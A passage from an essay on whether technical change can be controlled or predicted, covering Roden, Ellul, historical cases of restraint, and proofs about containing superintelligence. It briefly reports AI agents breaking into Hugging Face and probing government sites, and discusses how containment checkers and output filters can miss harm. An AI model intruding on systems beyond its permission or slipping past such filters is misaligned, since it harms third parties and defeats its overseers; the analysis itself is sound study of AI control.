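3. In a new setting it meets new problems and other techniques, so people find new uses for it.
4. These uses create opportunities for further techniques, which people can also repeat elsewhere. Technical change therefore augments itself.
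5. No person or institution controls all the settings in which this happens, so nobody controls the process as a whole.
6. Because techniques have no built-in purpose, the process doesn't impose any particular set of values.

The fourth step is Roden's version of self-augmentation. In a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he writes that techniques have "a multiplicative effect on the development of other techniques", including those in separate fields.

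Graphics processors are a good example. Companies such as Nvidia designed these chips to draw scenes in video games, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic for many points at once. Training a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting a large set of numbers, turned out to need much the same arithmetic. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on two gaming cards and won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Other researchers copied the method, and manufacturers began to design chips specifically for neural networks. Those chips made larger networks practical, which created new work for designers of data centres and cooling systems.

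Computers had a similar history. According to *The Technological System*, another chapter of *Technique and Control*, the Allied armies in the Second World War wanted them to calculate the paths of artillery shells, and offices adopted them over the next fifty years.

However, planning played some part in the new use of graphics chips. In 2007 Nvidia released software that let programmers use its chips for general calculation. The company had deliberately made new uses possible, although it hadn't chosen this one.

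Simple arithmetic shows why opportunities grow so quickly. The number of possible pairs among *n* techniques is

n(n − 1) / 2

so 10 techniques give 45 pairs, and 100 techniques give 4,950. Ten times as many techniques give 110 times as many pairs. Most pairs are useless, and few people have had a reason to combine dentistry with beekeeping. But if one pair in a hundred led to something new, 10 techniques would on average yield less than one further technique, while 100 would yield about fifty.

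This formula counts opportunities, but somebody still has to try them. If there were money for 100 trials a year, investors would have to leave 4,850 of the 4,950 pairs untried in the first year. The more opportunities there are, the more the result depends on who selects among them. Self-augmentation therefore gives people more to choose between, which hardly fits the idea that the process leaves no room for choice. It does make prevention difficult, because when one investor turns a combination down, another may still fund it.

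The last step of Roden's argument distinguishes him most clearly from Ellul. Roden later wrote that technology as a whole serves no end and is not even "an autonomous monster ruled by impersonal principles of efficiency". Winner's examples fit this view better than they might seem to. Multiple-choice tests encouraged schools to neglect writing, but in the same period word processors and email encouraged office workers to write more than ever. Roden can accept that particular technologies are biased while denying that technology as a whole is biased in one direction.

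His argument still needs a small qualification. The process favours techniques that are easy to copy, because they will spread further than techniques that take years to learn. That bias isn't a moral value, but it could matter a great deal if an easily copied technique were dangerous.

Based on Roden's chapter, the reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that we may have to adjust our moral outlook to technology instead of trying to do the reverse. Roden's theory doesn't support this suggestion, because if technical change doesn't determine which values we should hold, it gives us no reason to give up the ones we have.

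### The case for human choice

Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher in the tradition of the Frankfurt School, argues that technical requirements alone seldom determine a device's design. Several designs usually work about equally well, and they benefit different people, so politics can influence which one is chosen. One of his examples is the steamboat boiler. In the United States, exploding boilers killed or injured more than 5,000 people between 1816, when regulation was first discussed, and 1852, when Congress imposed it. Throughout that time, passengers kept buying tickets and owners kept installing cheap boilers. Once the law required safer ones, engineers came to regard the safety features as part of what a boiler is.

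This example is a strong reply to Ellul's argument for automatism. An engineer in 1870 who calculated which boiler was most efficient would have compared only those that met the standard. Her choice might have seemed automatic, but it was automatic only because Congress had already ruled out the other boilers.

The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker found similar room for choice in the history of the bicycle. In the 1870s the typical bicycle had an enormous front wheel with the pedals fixed to it. Athletic young men admired it as fast and daring, while many women and older men considered it dangerous. These groups judged the bicycle by different standards, so no single measure could have shown which design was best. When air-filled tyres appeared, their promoters presented them as a cure for vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at them until riders with air tyres began to win. By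 the end of the century most people had settled on a low bicycle with a chain, which in hindsight looks like the design engineers were bound to reach.

The bicycle's history shows that technology doesn't follow a single track, but it is weaker evidence against Roden's argument. Bicycles could have turned out differently even if nobody controlled the outcome. Racers, tyre makers and women who wanted to ride all influenced the design, but none of them could dictate it. Feenberg's example is better evidence that technology can be steered, because Congress decided that boilers should be safer and succeeded in making them so, though it took 36 years.

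Vaccari criticizes the effects of talking about technology as if it acted by itself. He lists headlines, such as one about how technology will change the clothes we wear, that make technology the subject and mention no manufacturer. He argues that this way of talking has the ideological function of "occluding the real forces at work behind technological change". His main targets are the engineer Ray Kurzweil, who expects accelerating progress to end in a merger of human and machine intelligence, and the writer Kevin Kelly, who describes the world's technology as one great organism. Vaccari objects that a few powerful people manage the process that both men present as spontaneous. People who consider a technology inevitable may also help to make it so, since they have a reason to invest in it and no reason to resist it.

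If a supermarket chain replaces its cashiers with self-service tills, a newspaper might report that automation has destroyed 2,000 jobs. That report leaves out the directors, who compared the price of the tills with the cashiers' wages and could have decided otherwise. A history of early printing also has to include the people who made the decisions. *The Technological System* draws on the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein, who showed that the church, the state and scholars all used the press for their own ends, while printers with debts to pay had to keep looking for new markets. Describing only how one technique led to another would not explain why printers were so eager to try new things.

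Vaccari is right about the headlines and about Kelly. But a claim can be true even if it is convenient for powerful people. Vaccari draws on the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon rather than returning to instrumentalism. Simondon held that technical objects develop partly by their own norms, and that commercial pressure often hinders this development.

The criticism still exposes a gap in new substantivism, which doesn't treat technology as a monster or an organism but also contains very little about power. Even if nobody controls technology as a whole, a few people can have vastly more influence over it than everyone else. The head of a chip company affects which neural networks exist far more than a schoolteacher does. Someone who wanted to steer AI would need to find such people, and a theory about techniques and their combinations doesn't help with that.

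### Does a lack of design imply a lack of control?

The fact that nobody designed technology as a whole does not support Roden's fifth step, because people can still control such a system. Judges built up English common law over centuries, one case at a time, yet Parliament can change any rule in it by passing an Act. Conversely, a firm may design every part of a dam and lose control of it in a flood.

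Roden's better reason is that people can repeat techniques anywhere. Parliament can change the common law because it has authority over all the courts that apply it, but no institution has authority over every workshop, laboratory and computer in the world. When one government bans an experiment, researchers may carry it out in another country. This supports the conclusion that nobody controls technology as a whole, at least if control means choosing its overall course.

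The argument about control, however, requires the conclusion that there is something nobody can control, and this doesn't follow from the claim that nobody can control everything. Suppose there were a hundred dangerous technologies, and a different government could block each one. No government would control them all, but every technology would be under some government's control. The change that might produce a posthuman is only part of technical change, and whether anyone can steer it depends on what it requires. If it required chips that only a few factories could make, the governments responsible for those factories could restrict it, but perhaps nobody could if it required only published gene sequences and equipment that fits in a garage.

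People can also control technical change without choosing its course. A gardener doesn't decide where each shoot of a hedge will appear, but she can keep the hedge below two metres by trimming the top. Similarly, governments might prevent particular results without being able to plan or foresee the rest.

### The record of restraint

*Cornelius Castoriadis and Jacques Ellul on the dilemmas of technical autonomy* (Nikoletos, 2024) explains that the philosopher Castoriadis shared much of Ellul's concern about autonomous technology but thought that societies should limit themselves by democratic means. If technique were as autonomous as Ellul believed, attempts at self-limitation would always fail. The table lists four well-known attempts, not all of them democratic.

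| Case | What people restrained | Who did so | How long | What went on regardless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms | Molecular biologists, voluntarily | July 1974 to February 1975, then safety rules | Other genetic research |
| Human reproductive cloning | Creating a child with the genes of an existing person | Dozens of governments, with support from scientific bodies | Since the late 1990s | Animal cloning, and cloned human embryos for research |
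| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Making and using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar substances | Governments, under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 | Since 1989 | Some illegal production |
| Biological weapons | Developing, making and storing them | Governments, under a convention of 1972 | Since 1975 | A secret Soviet programme until the early 1990s |

The biologists who paused their DNA experiments feared that bacteria carrying genes for antibiotic resistance, or genes from tumour viruses, might escape and spread. At a conference in Asilomar, California, they agreed on precautions, with stricter ones for experiments they judged more dangerous, and most of the work then went ahead. In 1978 scientists used the new methods to make human insulin in bacteria. The biologists had never intended to stop the field, so the episode shows only that they could delay it and make it safer. Even that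 is a difficulty for Ellul's view, because ambitious people chose not to do experiments that were possible and promising.

The restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. Scientists have cloned sheep, dogs and monkeys, but nobody has produced good evidence of a cloned child. Bans are only part of the reason. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb to result from 277 reconstructed eggs, so an attempt with humans would probably mean many failed pregnancies, and few people want a clone enough to accept that. The bans also apply to one use of a technique that has kept spreading to other uses. In 2013 researchers in Oregon used the same basic method to make human embryos and took stem cells from them. Roden's theory predicts this pattern, except that people have so far held back from the use they most objected to.

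CFCs provide the best evidence that people can steer technical change, because a great many people wanted to keep using them. The political scientist David Collingridge had warned that technologies become hard to change once they are established, and CFCs had been in refrigerators for more than fifty years when governments agreed by treaty to restrict them. Governments have since ended about 99 per cent of the production and use of the substances the treaty controls. It helped that relatively few companies made CFCs and that those companies could sell substitutes. Cheating was also hard to hide. In 2018 scientists who monitor the atmosphere reported that someone was again releasing a banned CFC. They later traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell.

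One family of substitutes, however, consists of powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those as well. The solution to one technical problem had created another, as one would expect if technology is self-augmenting, but governments noticed both problems and changed course each time.

The convention banning biological weapons had no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to the programme only in 1992. The convention didn't stop the Soviet government from cheating, because it saw a military advantage in doing so and expected to get away with it. The convention may have restrained governments that meant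 to comply, though the United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969.

People can sometimes steer a particular technology for decades, and they do best when there are few producers, cheating is visible and substitutes exist. AI meets only some of these conditions. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, and a large data centre is hard to conceal, but anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it like any other file.

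AI companies' restraint in 2026 was brief and mostly applied to their own work. In July, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026) that the company would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

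These pauses are better evidence of oversight than of steering. They show that a company could still stop its own training when it wanted to, but they had no direct effect on what its competitors built.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence was an attempt to bind several companies at once. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, as Forbes explained in *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (September 2026). But it is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. On 4 October Trump appointed Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (October 2026).

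By 7 October the accord was eight days old, so it had no record to judge. An earlier promise suggests that competition could weaken it. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

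## Arguments that technical change is unpredictable

People can prevent a harmful technology only if they know what they are trying to prevent. Governments, for example, agreed to restrict CFCs only after chemists had worked out what these substances did to the ozone layer. The fourth step of the argument about control is that nobody can foresee the arrival and nature of posthumans in time to prevent them.

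Someone might want to predict four things about plants like the one in the desert: when the first one will run without people, what kind of technology will make this possible, how the plant will behave on a given day, and how it will affect everyone else. Several well-known general arguments against prediction differ greatly in which of these they apply to.

### Knowledge nobody has yet

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper attacked what he called historicism, the view that social scientists can discover laws of historical development and use them to predict the future of society. Marxism was one of his main targets. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he had worked out most of the book's arguments by 1935 but thought they showed only that historicism was a fruitless method. In the preface he claimed to have refuted it since then "for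 strictly logical reasons". In outline, the refutation is:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.

The second step depends on the point that nobody can know today what people will first learn tomorrow. Suppose a chemist announces that in 2040 her colleagues will discover that a certain compound cures malaria. If she has good evidence that it does, she has already made the discovery, so nobody will make it in 2040.

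Alasdair MacIntyre applied the same idea to inventions in *After Virtue* (1981). He imagined someone in the Old Stone Age predicting that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the forecaster has to describe a rim, spokes and an axle, and in doing so he invents the wheel himself.

Popper did not think this ruled out all social prediction. He thought economists, for example, could test their theories by predicting what would happen under stated conditions. An essay on Mises Wire mentions the objection that Popper was wrong to call Marx a historicist because Marx described only tendencies. Someone who claims only that machines tend to need fewer people as they improve could make the same defense.

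The argument's main weakness is that people can often predict that they will learn something without knowing what they will learn. A patient waiting for a test result can predict that on Friday she will know whether she has a disease. She already knows both possible answers and can plan for each.

Inventors are sometimes in a similar position. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realized that an element that released two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction and give off enormous energy. He didn't know which element, if any, would do this. Five years later, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons split uranium. Szilard could describe the invention in advance because he described what it would do, whereas MacIntyre's forecaster had to describe how a wheel is built, which is most of the invention when the device is so simple.

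Roden also defines a posthuman by what it does, and in 1863 Butler could imagine machines that reproduced without people. Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments therefore allow people to predict that posthumans will arise, but not to know which undiscovered idea will make them possible. Without that knowledge, a government might not know which laboratories to inspect.

### Results that only running a process reveals

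Roden's own argument uses diachronic emergence, a concept he takes from the philosophers Mark Bedau and Paul Humphreys. A result is diachronically emergent if a process produces it over time and people can discover it only by letting the process run, not by inferring it from the starting state.

A cellular automaton shows how this can happen even when the rules are simple. Imagine a long row of cells, each either on (1) or off (0), which all change together at every step. A cell will be on at the next step in two cases:

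- Its left neighbour is on, and both the cell itself and its right neighbour are off.
- Its left neighbour is off, and the cell itself or its right neighbour (or both) is on.

In every other case it will be off. If a single cell is on at the start, the row develops like this:

| Step | From the first cell that is on to the last | Middle cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 | 1 |
| 2 | 11001 | 0 |
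| 3 | 1101111 | 1 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 1 |
| 5 | 11011110111 | 1 |
| 6 | 1100100001001 | 0 |

The rule is deterministic, but it isn't obvious how to find whether the middle cell is on at step 1,000 without working through the earlier steps. Under a different rule, which turns a cell on whenever it or a neighbour was on, 2*n* + 1 cells are on after *n* steps, so we can calculate that 2,001 are on after 1,000 steps without working through them. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the first rule's middle cell when Stephen Wolfram, who made the rule famous as Rule 30, offered prizes in 2019 for answers to questions about it.

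People can predict a good deal about this automaton even without a shortcut. A change spreads by at most one cell per step, so after 1,000 steps every cell more than 1,000 places from the start must still be off. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy cites Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who showed that a simpler automaton can reproduce the large-scale patterns of some automata whose details no shortcut can predict. An overseer may need only this kind of knowledge, since she can keep people at a safe distance from a machine without knowing each of its movements.

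Roden thinks it plausible that any disconnection would be diachronically emergent. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Disconnection has no precedent, and technologies with little in common might cause it.
2. The only sure way to show that a technology is feasible is to build a working model.
3. Before then, nobody has reliable grounds for thinking that a particular technology could cause a disconnection.
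4. Once a working model exists, a disconnection may already be about to begin.

The second step is too strict. The first crewed Moon landing had no precedent, but years before anyone built the spacecraft, engineers could infer from what they knew about rockets and gravity that it was probably feasible. A lack of precedent therefore doesn't establish diachronic emergence, which requires that the result can't be inferred at all. Roden has shown at most that people currently lack the knowledge to predict a disconnection, and they might acquire it.

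In an earlier abstract, Roden derived the same conclusion from DeLanda's flat ontology, in which everything is an individual. He added that nobody could anticipate a disconnection without running simulations so powerful that they might cause a singularity themselves. But flat ontology doesn't make things unpredictable. The Earth and the Moon are individuals, and astronomers can calculate eclipses centuries ahead. An inspector also wouldn't have to simulate all of human society to learn whether one plant could keep running without deliveries.

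Roden cites the development of programming languages from nineteenth-century logic as a historical example, which he thinks nobody at the time could have foreseen. However, Charles Babbage was designing a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s, before Boole published his main work on logic. In 1843 Ada Lovelace suggested that such a machine might compose music. By 1870 the economist William Stanley Jevons had built a keyboard-operated machine that drew conclusions using a version of Boole's logic. A well-informed Victorian could therefore have predicted that machines would one day do logic, but probably not that much of the world's trade would depend on them.

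The example is good evidence that people may fail to foresee an idea's consequences a century ahead. It doesn't show that they would be equally ignorant a year ahead, or that the consequences were impossible to infer, since forecasters also miss things they could have worked out.

Roden does not think disconnections would stay unpredictable. Following Humphreys, he points out that once people have seen what produced an emergent result, they can predict further results of the same type. This would help much less if the first disconnection were a disaster that left no one able to learn from it than if it were an escaped soil bacterium.

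### Uses nobody can list

Popper's argument concerns ideas that people don't have yet. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman argues that we can't even predict what people will do with the things they already have. He gives the example of a screwdriver. Someone can turn a screw with it, open a tin of paint, wedge a door, or tie it to a stick and spear a fish. His argument can be put in four steps:

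1. The uses of a thing depend on what else is around and what someone is trying to do.
2. There is no definite number of such situations.
3. The uses have no natural order, so knowing some of them doesn't let anyone deduce the next.
4. No procedure can therefore list all the uses of a screwdriver.

Kauffman extends the argument to evolution, where an organ may acquire a function it didn't have before. Biologists think that the swim bladder, which keeps many fish from sinking, evolved from the lungs of earlier fish. In his view, nobody who studied those earlier fish could have listed in advance everything their lungs might become.

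Kauffman concludes that we can't assign probabilities to such developments either. Nobody can predict the results of 10,000 coin tosses, but there are exactly 2^10,000 possible sequences, so a statistician can calculate how likely any result is. Without a complete list of possible uses, she can't divide the probability among them.

One could object that a simple program could list every use that anyone could describe in a thousand English words or fewer, by printing every possible string of words up to that length. Kauffman could fairly reply that the list would be worthless, because nothing on it would separate the real uses from the nonsense.

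A better objection is that people seldom need a complete list of possibilities. Prison officers keep screwdrivers out of cells without listing everything a prisoner could do with one. Broad categories also let people estimate probabilities. A person either will or will not go to hospital with a screwdriver wound this year, and hospital records allow a fair estimate of the chance. Physics also limits the possibilities, since a screwdriver cannot be used to heat a house.

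Estimates of how long a machine can survive alone could be too low for the reason Kauffman gives. If the desert plant's control program found that a by-product of smelting could replace its lubricant, the plant would run for longer than the three years the inspector estimated, even though she had counted the barrels of lubricant correctly. She could guard against this by repeating the trial after each change to the plant, but she couldn't check every possible substitute in advance.

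### Minds greater than ours

Vinge thought that prediction would fail once minds much greater than ours existed. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he suggests that science-fiction writers had felt the difficulty first, as "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead. Now their most careful extrapolations soon led to a world they couldn't imagine. The reasoning behind this seems to be:

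1. We predict what intelligent beings will do by working out what we would do in their place.
2. We can't work out the thoughts of a being far more intelligent than we are.
3. Once such beings dominate events, we can't predict what will happen.

The first step describes only one way of making predictions. In 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won a match against Garry Kasparov. Its builders didn't know which move it would make next, and they couldn't have beaten Kasparov themselves, but they knew it was designed to win at chess and had reason to think it would play well.

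With players whose strengths are known, such predictions can be precise. In the usual rating system, a player whose rating is *D* points above her opponent's should on average win this share of the points:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

For a lead of 800 points this is about 0.99, so a spectator who barely knows the rules can predict the winner almost as reliably as a grandmaster can.

Chess is an unusually easy case, however, because the rules define what counts as winning and which moves are possible. Someone facing a posthuman might know neither its goals nor what it could do to achieve them.

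Yampolskiy gives a short proof that no person can exactly predict a superintelligence's decisions, even knowing its goals. Suppose someone could. She could then make the same decisions herself, so she would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as more intelligent than any person.

Even if this argument is sound, an overseer could still predict some of the system's decisions. For example, a weak chess player can predict that a strong one will take an unprotected queen, and anyone can predict a move when only one is legal. The overseer might also predict decisions by means other than her own reasoning. If she ran an exact copy of Deep Blue under the same conditions on a faster computer, she could learn each move before it was played, even if she were bad at chess. Yampolskiy could reply that the computer would be doing the predicting. But an overseer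 may use a computer, so the reply makes no difference to her as long as she has a copy of the system and can give it the same information.

A system doesn't have to be more intelligent than people to surprise them. Yampolskiy quotes a suggestion that an AI might look for solutions where people don't. The desert plant could be rather stupid and still do things its inspector would never have thought of.

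Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than guessing about a superintelligence, and he reports several attempts to do so. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggests starting with what the laws of physics exclude. Nick Bostrom expects that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also thinks we could partly predict the behavior of competing superintelligences from economic theory, and learn a lot about the future by asking what values their creators are likely to have.

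Nielsen's suggestion is the safest because it requires no assumptions about what a superintelligence wants. Bostrom's last suggestion works only if the creators succeed in passing on their values. If the second step of the argument about control is correct, and nothing guarantees that posthumans would share our values, then we may learn very little from knowing the creators' values.

Yampolskiy concludes that because AI is unpredictable, people can make it safer but never completely safe. This doesn't follow, because an unpredictable system can still be safe if its possible actions are limited. Nobody in the audience could predict Deep Blue's moves, for example, but they were in no danger because it could only choose chess moves. Yampolskiy's proof covers only the prediction of decisions. To show that no AI could be completely safe, he would also need to show that every limit on what a superintelligence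 can do might fail, which may be true.

### A test for every program

Yampolskiy also quotes the suggestion that people might predict the consequences of running a program by inspecting its design, even if they can't predict its exact actions. A result in the theory of computation limits how far anyone could automate such inspections.

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a much more general result. Rice's theorem concerns properties that depend only on what output a program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property. For example, no method can determine for every program whether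 it ever outputs the number 7.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this kind of reasoning to safety. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever it would harm people and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a way to recognize harmful programs. They prove that no perfect one exists:

1. Suppose a checker could always determine, in a finite time, whether running a program would harm people.
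2. Take any program T and any input for it. Write a new program that first runs T on that input, cut off from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if and only if T stops. If T runs forever, the program never reaches the harmful part.
4. By examining the new program, the checker would therefore reveal whether T stops.
5. Turing proved that nothing can reveal this for every T, so the checker can't exist.

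They then assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world. They conclude from this that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

The proof is sound, but it is about a checker that never approves a harmful program and never rejects a harmless one. It doesn't rule out a cautious checker that approves only programs it can prove safe. Such a checker would reject some harmless programs, but it would never approve a harmful one as long as its definition of harm was right. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that approximate methods can work on such problems, possibly with a very small error rate.

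Rice's theorem also doesn't prevent people from proving things about particular programs, because it only rules out methods that work for every possible program. Consider a program that controls a lift in a building with six floors. At any moment the lift is at or nearest one of the six floors, is moving or still, and has its doors open or closed, which makes 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 states. An engineer can check what the program does in each state and prove that it never opens the doors while the lift is moving.

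Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge make the same objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They compare the situation with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this point, which is why they assumed that a superintelligence could run any program. The CSER researchers reply that engineers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that a useful AI would have little reason to run them. They concede that a complex program may still be unpredictable in practice and have serious unintended effects.

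The concession matters because proofs about particular programs can be very hard to find. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate this with "busy beavers", tiny programs that do as much as possible before they stop. In 1989 two researchers found one with five internal states that runs for 47,176,870 steps. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, nobody knew whether another five-state program ran longer before stopping, because researchers had been unable to analyze about forty of them. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that none does. People solved this case of a problem that has no general solution, but it took 35 years, and the programs were far simpler than any modern AI.

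Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose to avoid the difficulty by building AI only from parts that engineers have proved safe and making sure it always stops. If a system always stops and its input has a fixed length of *L* bits, someone could in principle test all 2^*L* inputs, but even 300 bits allow about 2 × 10^90 inputs, far too many to test in practice. They therefore suggest a filter, a second program that judges each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default.

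The filter blocks everything the judging program rejects, but someone has to write that program, which Melo and colleagues call the main difficulty. They also warn that a system that always stops may no longer do so once someone runs it in a loop as an agent, unless the number of steps is limited. Even with a limit, a judging program that examines one output at a time could miss harm that several outputs cause together. For example, it might approve a purchase of fertilizer one day and fuel the next, even though someone could make a bomb from the two.

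In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can determine in general whether a self-modifying system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change, though he accepts that people may be able to verify one fixed system. Having a second AI do the checking doesn't help, he argues, because a supervisor able to check a general AI would itself be a general AI that needed checking.

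This is again a limit on judging every case. A lift controller might be able to change the order in which it visits floors but not the part that keeps the doors shut. An engineer could prove that this part would work after any number of revisions. Gumbau Mezquita would answer that such a controller is no longer fully general, and he treats such restrictions as necessary for a guarantee. He is right that a guarantee requires giving up some generality, but people might well want to make that trade.

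Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, questions whether Rice's theorem applies to containment. The theorem covers only properties that depend on a program's outputs, but safety may also depend on how a program produces them. For example, two programs could always give the same answers while one of them briefly writes a secret in its memory where an observer could read it. Only the other program is contained. This is a good objection to relying on Rice's theorem, but the main proof by Alfonseca and colleagues uses the halting problem directly. Fox's example affects that proof only by casting doubt on its assumption that running the program T in isolation is harmless. Fox also suspects that no general test for containment exists, even though Rice's theorem doesn't show this.

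The same disagreement applies to whether people could tell that a superintelligence had arrived. Alfonseca and colleagues use Rice's theorem to argue that no general method could recognize one. Fox replies that intelligence depends partly on speed, since nobody would be impressed by a chatbot that took a year to answer a question, and Rice's theorem doesn't cover speed. The theorem is even less relevant to posthumans, because whether the desert plant needs people depends on its supplies as well as its program.

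### What each argument rules out

None of these arguments shows that the date of a technical change is always unpredictable. Vinge gave a range of years for the event after which he thought prediction would fail. The table shows what each argument would rule out if its premises were true.

| Argument | Date | Kind | Behaviour | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future knowledge (Popper, MacIntyre) | Only where it depends on an idea nobody has had | How an undiscovered invention will work, but not always what it will do | Nothing about existing systems | Those that depend on new knowledge |
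| Diachronic emergence (Roden) | The date of the first disconnection, though Roden doesn't show that it would be emergent | Which technology will cause it, with the same reservation | Details, but not outer limits | Those of the first disconnection, but not of later ones like it |
| Unlistable uses (Kauffman) | Nothing | A complete list of what existing things could become | A complete list of what a system might do with what it has | A complete list, but not broad categories |
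| Greater minds (Vinge, Yampolskiy) | Nothing | Nothing | Every exact decision, but not the likely outcome where the goal is known | Those that depend on unknown goals or abilities |
| Computability (Rice, Alfonseca and colleagues) | Nothing | Nothing | A perfect test for all programs, but not proofs about particular ones | A perfect test of whether any given program will cause harm |

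## Forecasting technology and the timing of control

People can often predict how an existing technology will improve, although nobody can predict an idea that no one has had. A plant that ran without people would need cheap solar panels, robots and machine tools. If a government could forecast their costs, it could estimate when somebody might be able to afford such a plant. The forecast would help the government keep control only if it could act in time.

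### Wright's law

In 1936 the aerospace engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubled. In what people now call Wright's law, the cost of the *x*th unit is

C(x) = C₁ · x^(−b)

where C₁ is the cost of the first unit and *b* measures how quickly costs fall. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If it falls by 20% per doubling, 2^(−b) is 0.8 and *b* is about 0.32.

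| Doublings | Total units made | Cost as a share of the first unit's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 80% |
| 2 | 4 | 64% |
| 5 | 32 | 33% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11% |

If the first repair robot of some type cost $500,000, the 1,024th would cost about $54,000. The first doubling of total production takes one extra robot and the tenth takes 512, so costs fall more and more slowly unless production keeps growing.

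Solar panels are the best-known example. According to Our World in Data's *Learning curves* (2023), their price fell from $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, while total installed capacity doubled almost 21 times. The page gives the price drop per doubling as 19.3%, calculated from these figures, but they imply about 24%. A steady drop of 20% per doubling would have left the price at about $1 per watt.

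Forecasting a date with Wright's law also requires predicting how much people will produce. The generalized form of Moore's law avoids this by assuming that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. If total output doubles every two years and each doubling cuts costs by 20%, costs fall by about 10.6% a year, so both laws fit the data equally well.

This makes it hard to tell what causes the fall in costs. What's New Under the Sun's *How useful are learning curves, really?* describes an imaginary industry in which outside research cuts costs by 20% every two years, regardless of how much the industry produces. If each price cut doubles demand, the industry's record will look exactly like Wright's law, even though experience has contributed nothing.

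The Second World War provides better evidence, because armies ordered weapons for military reasons rather than because prices had fallen. The same essay reports a study of American war production in which experience accounted for 67% of the fall in working hours per vehicle and 40% of the fall in the total cost of each product. A government that wanted to delay cheap robots could therefore probably slow their improvement by limiting production, but not stop it.

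### Testing the forecasts

Researchers can test such laws by hindcasting, in which they make a forecast using only the data available in some past year and compare it with what happened. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six proposed laws this way on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, closely followed by Moore's law. However, Wright's law had an advantage because it predicts cost from output, and the test used actual later output, which a real forecaster wouldn't know.

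Errors grew steadily as forecasts reached further ahead. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues predicted that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they predicted 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The top of the range is four times the bottom for 2020 and more than 27 times the bottom for 2030.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied how fast errors should grow. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend, which means that it changes at a steady average rate but receives a random shock every year. A forecaster who estimates the trend from *m* past yearly changes and looks *τ* years ahead then makes two kinds of error. The shocks accumulate, and any mistake about the trend grows with every year. Measured in units of the technology's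 own yearly volatility, the average squared error should be

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

With five past changes, this gives 20 for a forecast five years ahead and 200 for one twenty years ahead, so the typical error is about three times as large at twenty years. With sixteen past changes, the typical twenty-year error would be about half as large as with five.

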